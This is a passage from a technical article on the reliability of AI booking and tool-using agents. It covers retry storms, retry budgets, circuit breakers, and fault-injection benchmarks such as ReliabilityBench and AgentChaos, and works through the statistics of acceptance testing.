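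A booking agent with a ten-minute hold can't wait 17 minutes, so the code that schedules retries must account for the deadline. Google recommends passing the remaining time along with every call. If the agent has 30 seconds and uses seven, including the model's thinking time, the next call gets a limit of 23 seconds.

### Retry storms

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose that the agent, the library that carries out its tool calls and the travel company's server each make up to three attempts, and that the airline's payment service is down. The server tries the payment service three times before it reports a failure. The library then calls the server twice more, which adds six attempts. The agent does all of this three times, so a single payment request becomes

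$$3\times 3\times 3=27$$

calls to the payment service. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* works through the same sum. With four attempts at each of three layers, Google gets 64 calls, and AWS gets 243 with three attempts at each of five layers. If each of the 27 calls takes 30 seconds to time out, the traveller waits 13.5 minutes to learn that the payment failed.

Retries multiply the load only when failures persist. If calls failed independently 15% of the time, a layer that tried each call up to three times would add only about 17% to the load. A stress test that injects independent random failures will therefore not reveal a retry storm.

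When overload causes the failures, retries can also prolong it. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests per second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which the clients send again a second later, so it now receives 10,200 and rejects 200. The excess keeps growing and may persist even after new demand falls below the limit.

The usual remedy is to retry at only one layer and to set a retry budget, a limit that many calls share. Google suggests, for example, 60 retries per minute for each running program, after which the program stops retrying failed calls. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a similar quota in the default settings of AWS's client libraries. An agent complicates this because the model can repeat a call after the library has stopped retrying, and the model has no information about how many other agents are retrying. AWS therefore advises companies to count retries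 in a store that all their concurrent agent runs share, and to reject further retries when the total budget runs out.

A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service once too many have failed. AWS warns in its guide to retries that circuit breakers are hard to test and can delay recovery, but recommends them in its guidance on agents. They may suit agents better than ordinary clients, because an immediate, clear refusal leaves the model time to find another way to do the task.

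### Decisions for code and for the model

Either ordinary code or the model can make each decision about a failed call, and both options usually have advantages.

| Decision | Case for code | Case for the model |
|---|---|---|
| How long to wait | It has a clock and needs no tokens | It may know how urgent the task is |
| Whether to repeat the same call | It is quick and can follow a shared budget | It may know that the call is no longer needed |
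| How to correct a rejected request | It can repair known formatting errors | It can read an unfamiliar error message |
| Which substitute to use | A fixed order is easy to test | It can judge whether a substitute meets the user's needs |
| Whether a result is wrong | It can reject impossible values cheaply | It can compare the result with the purpose of the task |
| When to stop | It can enforce a limit | It can explain what remains undone |

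Letting code handle retries is safe only if the code has the right information. Li found that a library can negate a model's caution by blindly repeating timed-out changes that the model would have checked first.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) offers a way to test this division of work on a particular agent. The software records a normal run, including every tool's reply, then reruns the task with one of the recorded replies changed, for example to a timeout. Finally, it adds a proposed fix and injects the same fault again. Calls that do not match the recording go to the live tools, so those tools have to be read-only or isolated.

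Mazumder and Lia tested several fixes on Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest agent in their comparison, using ten scenarios for each type of fault. An automatic retry in code raised its passes on timeouts from three to ten. On stale data, it passed four scenarios without a fix, and no fix improved on that. This supports leaving retries to code, but it doesn't show that models judge data well. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the five agents, passed only five of the ten stale-data scenarios. In one scenario, three agents presented a 2011 figure as India's current population even though the tool's reply included the year, an error that code comparing dates could have caught.

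The perfect score for retries is largely a result of the test design, since the fault affects only one call and the next attempt gets the real reply. The same retry raised passes on denied permissions from 3 to 10, although repeating a call rarely restores a missing permission in practice. Small differences mean little here, because when a tool returned an answer to the wrong question, Llama without fixes passed one scenario in the comparison of agents and three in the test of fixes. With all the fixes enabled, Llama passed only six of the ten timeout scenarios. That drop may be due to chance, but it is a reason to test fixes in combination.

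### Objectives and planned failures

Engineers need to set a target before a stress test can pass or fail. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) describes a service-level objective as a promise that a service will almost always be up and fast, with "almost always" defined by precise numbers. A booking agent might have to deliver the right ticket or a clear handover to a clerk within five minutes in 98% of cases, and double-charge fewer than one traveller in 10,000. It needs both targets because, under a single success rate, a handover and a double charge would count as equally bad.

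Treynor and colleagues stress that a service's availability depends on the services it relies on. If an agent needs six tools that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all six work only 99.4% of the time. To do better, the agent has to recover from some failures.

Chaos engineering checks such protections. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) defines it as injecting controlled faults into a running production system. Google suggests tests such as cutting off a supporting service or quickly removing part of the system's capacity, while keeping spare capacity ready in case the protections fail.

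For agents, AWS's *Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault-injection tests at least monthly and outside production. It advises engineers to write down in advance which fallback should start, how much loss of service is acceptable and how long recovery may take, and not to release a new version if the agent misses these criteria. AWS also recommends quarterly "game days", on which staff practise responding to deliberate failures. Testing outside production is sensible for agents that spend money, but it misses the retries and rate limits that appear only under real traffic.

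Older research on databases and storage systems can help engineers decide which faults to inject. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the principles from this research apply to agents but the numerical results do not. One principle is to work backwards from a successful outcome. For a booking, an engineer would list what the ticket depended on, such as the hold, the price and the payment, and then make each one fail.

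### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* applies chaos engineering to agents in a fixed set of tests. It measures success as a function of three settings:

$$R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda).$$

Here *k* is the number of repeated runs that must all succeed, *ε* is how heavily the benchmark rewords the task, and *λ* is how often tools fail. The 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping.

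The experiments used 1,280 episodes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each ran 480, covering every combination of three levels of rewording, two levels of faults and two types of agent. The other 320 compared kinds of fault. Rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Injecting faults into about 17.5% of calls, the medium level, lowered it by 7.5 points for a simple agent and 10 points for one that reflects in writing on its failures.

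The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 90%), and the self-reflecting agent from 35 of 52 (67.3%). The paper suggests that extra reflection may make faults worse, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. These rates may cover only explicit errors, since the benchmark's comparison of fault types leaves altered data out of its fault counts.

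The evidence that rate limits do the most harm is even weaker. Agents completed 75 of 80 episodes with rate limits, 77 with mixed faults and 79 with timeouts, so the ranking depends on only a few episodes.

Each task ran only twice in each combination of settings, which is too few runs to estimate how often an agent would succeed eight times in a row. Both models are well behind current ones. No data from deployed agents supports the paper's advice to expect 70% to 80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark.

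### Longer tasks and checkpoints

Short tasks can make an agent look more reliable than it will be on long ones. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long they would take a person, for a total of 23,392 episodes. With the basic agent loop, average single-run success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. They did not inject tool failures, which would lower success further.

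The type of work affected scores as much as its length did. On a 0-to-1 scale that gives partial credit, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of similar length.

Khanal and colleagues show that reliability clearly declines as tasks get longer, but not that errors reinforce one another. They conclude that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent, and support this with two models, including Qwen3 30B. That model solved 75.8% of short tasks, so it should solve 33% of long tasks if each is equivalent to four short ones. It solved 22%. But the same calculation underestimates long-task performance for eight of the study's ten models.

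Lee's comparison of successful and failed runs gives more direct evidence of that. After an agent called a tool that successful runs seldom used, it was 22.7 percentage points more likely to call another such tool next. Lee estimates that checking runs three quarters of the way through and restarting the third that had strayed furthest would raise the restarted runs' success rate by 8.8 points. A deployed system would need earlier successful runs for comparison, and it would have to estimate when a run was three quarters done. Restarting that late could also make the agent miss a deadline.

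Checkpointing saves the state after each verified part of a task, so a failure sends the agent back only to the last save. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks in this way and calculate that the success rate would approach that of short tasks, but this overstates the benefit of splitting alone. DeepSeek V3 solved 92.9% of short tasks, so it would finish four such parts in a row about 74% of the time, which is below the 79.8% it achieved on the longest tasks. If it could repeat each failed part once from a checkpoint, and the attempts were independent, it would finish all four 98% of the time. The gain comes from the repeats, which require a check that detects when a part has failed.

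The study also had an unplanned outage when three models reached their daily usage limits in a trial run, after the short tasks but before the long ones. This inflated their apparent success by up to 15%. Khanal and colleagues replaced them, and recommend that long tests report how many planned runs finished without such interruptions. Their software also stopped any run that made the same call three times within six steps. This saves money when an agent is stuck in a loop, but it could also stop an agent that was sensibly retrying a busy server.

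### Failures in the model's own interface

AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into the language model's replies rather than the tools' replies. It can return an error or an empty reply, cut a reply to 30% of its length, or garble the text. A fault can occur once, on every call, on a random 30% of calls, or on the first three calls. Together with some combined faults, these options give 65 settings.

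The results published with version 0.1.0 include four systems in which several agents solve short programming problems together. Averaged over the settings, faults lowered MapCoder's success rate by 46 to 49 percentage points with each of four models. MapCoder passes its work along a fixed chain from planner to coder to debugger, so a bad early reply affects every later step. The other three systems, whose agents debate or revise their work, lost 15 to 25 points.

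MapCoder ranks last with all four models, but the order of the other three systems varies, although the project's documentation describes the whole ranking as identical across models. An agent system's structure can therefore matter more than its model, though the evidence comes mainly from one fragile design.

Truncated replies did the most harm, and existing diagnostic methods identified them only 4.3% of the time (AgentChaos). As with tools, failures that look like normal output are harder to handle than error messages. The average loss does not predict how much agents would lose in normal use, because it includes settings in which every model call fails, whereas 2% to 5% of model calls returned an error in Datadog's records.

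### A worked acceptance test

Suppose that a booking task takes 20 calls, that 5% of calls meet a fault, and that the agent recovers from each fault as often as the simple agent in ReliabilityBench. By the formula for independent faults, its chance of completing the task is

$$\bigl(1-0.05\times(1-0.809)\bigr)^{20}\approx 82.5\%.$$

The self-reflecting agent's recovery rate gives a forecast task completion rate of 72%. Because the simple agent encountered only 47 faults in ReliabilityBench, its forecast could be anywhere from about 72% to 90%. An agent would have to recover from about 99% of faults to complete 99% of tasks.

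Before deployment, the engineer should also test the complete agent. If its true success rate is *s*, it passes *n* independent runs in a row with probability *sⁿ*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least *s*, the engineer needs enough runs to make that probability 5% or less:

$$s^n\le 0.05.$$

An agent must complete 299 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its success rate is at least 99%. Twenty successes in 20 runs show only that the rate is at least about 86%, at the same confidence level.

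| Test result | Success rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 runs, no failures | 86% |
| 59 runs, no failures | 95% |
| 299 runs, no failures | 99% |
| 473 runs, one failure | 99% |
| 2,995 runs, no failures | 99.9% |

An agent that succeeds exactly 99% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time would have about a 74% chance. The engineer must set the number of runs in advance, because an engineer who kept testing until a long enough streak appeared would eventually pass a much worse agent.

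The runs must also represent the work the agent will do. Repeating one booking 299 times shows only that the agent can make that booking. Model fees can be low: Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent per run with open models, or about $1.50 for 299 runs. Stronger models cost more, and so does building a safe copy of the tools.

### From test results to field performance

The 5% fault rate in the example is an assumption, and a company should replace it with rates from its own logs. AWS recommends tracking fault rates and response times for each tool. Testers can use the mix of faults that Iannillo and colleagues drew from bug reports to choose which faults to inject, but not to decide how often to inject them.

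Running the test at the measured fault rate may be wasteful. If only 0.1% of calls fail, about six of 299 runs with 20 calls each will include a fault. The engineer can instead inject faults often enough to measure recovery from each kind, then put those measurements and the fault rates from the logs into the formula. A separate set of runs at realistic rates can check the formula's result.

Bursts of failures can change the forecast more than the average failure rate does. Suppose code retries every failed call once before the model sees the error, and the agent recovers from 80.9% of the failures that remain. If the retries fail independently 5% of the time, the agent completes 99% of tasks. If they fail 60% of the time because the server is still overloaded, it completes 89%. Even that may be optimistic, since failures that persist after a retry are probably harder to recover from. The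 test should therefore replay outages of realistic length, with many agents running at once.

A test should also count a late success as a failure if the task has a deadline. The measured time has to include thinking, backoff between retries and waiting for a busy model server. Neither ReliabilityBench nor AgentCheck scores agents on how long recovery takes.

The engineer has to give each kind of failure a cost. Suppose handing a booking to a clerk costs $10 and a wrong booking costs $500. An agent that completes 95% of bookings and hands over the rest costs an average of 50 cents per request in failures. One that completes 98% and gets the rest wrong costs $10 per request, despite its higher success rate. Rare, expensive mistakes are hard to rule out by testing. To show with 95% confidence that an agent charges fewer than one traveller in 1,000 twice, an engineer would need 2,995 runs without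 a double charge. It is usually cheaper to prevent the mistake with an idempotency key.
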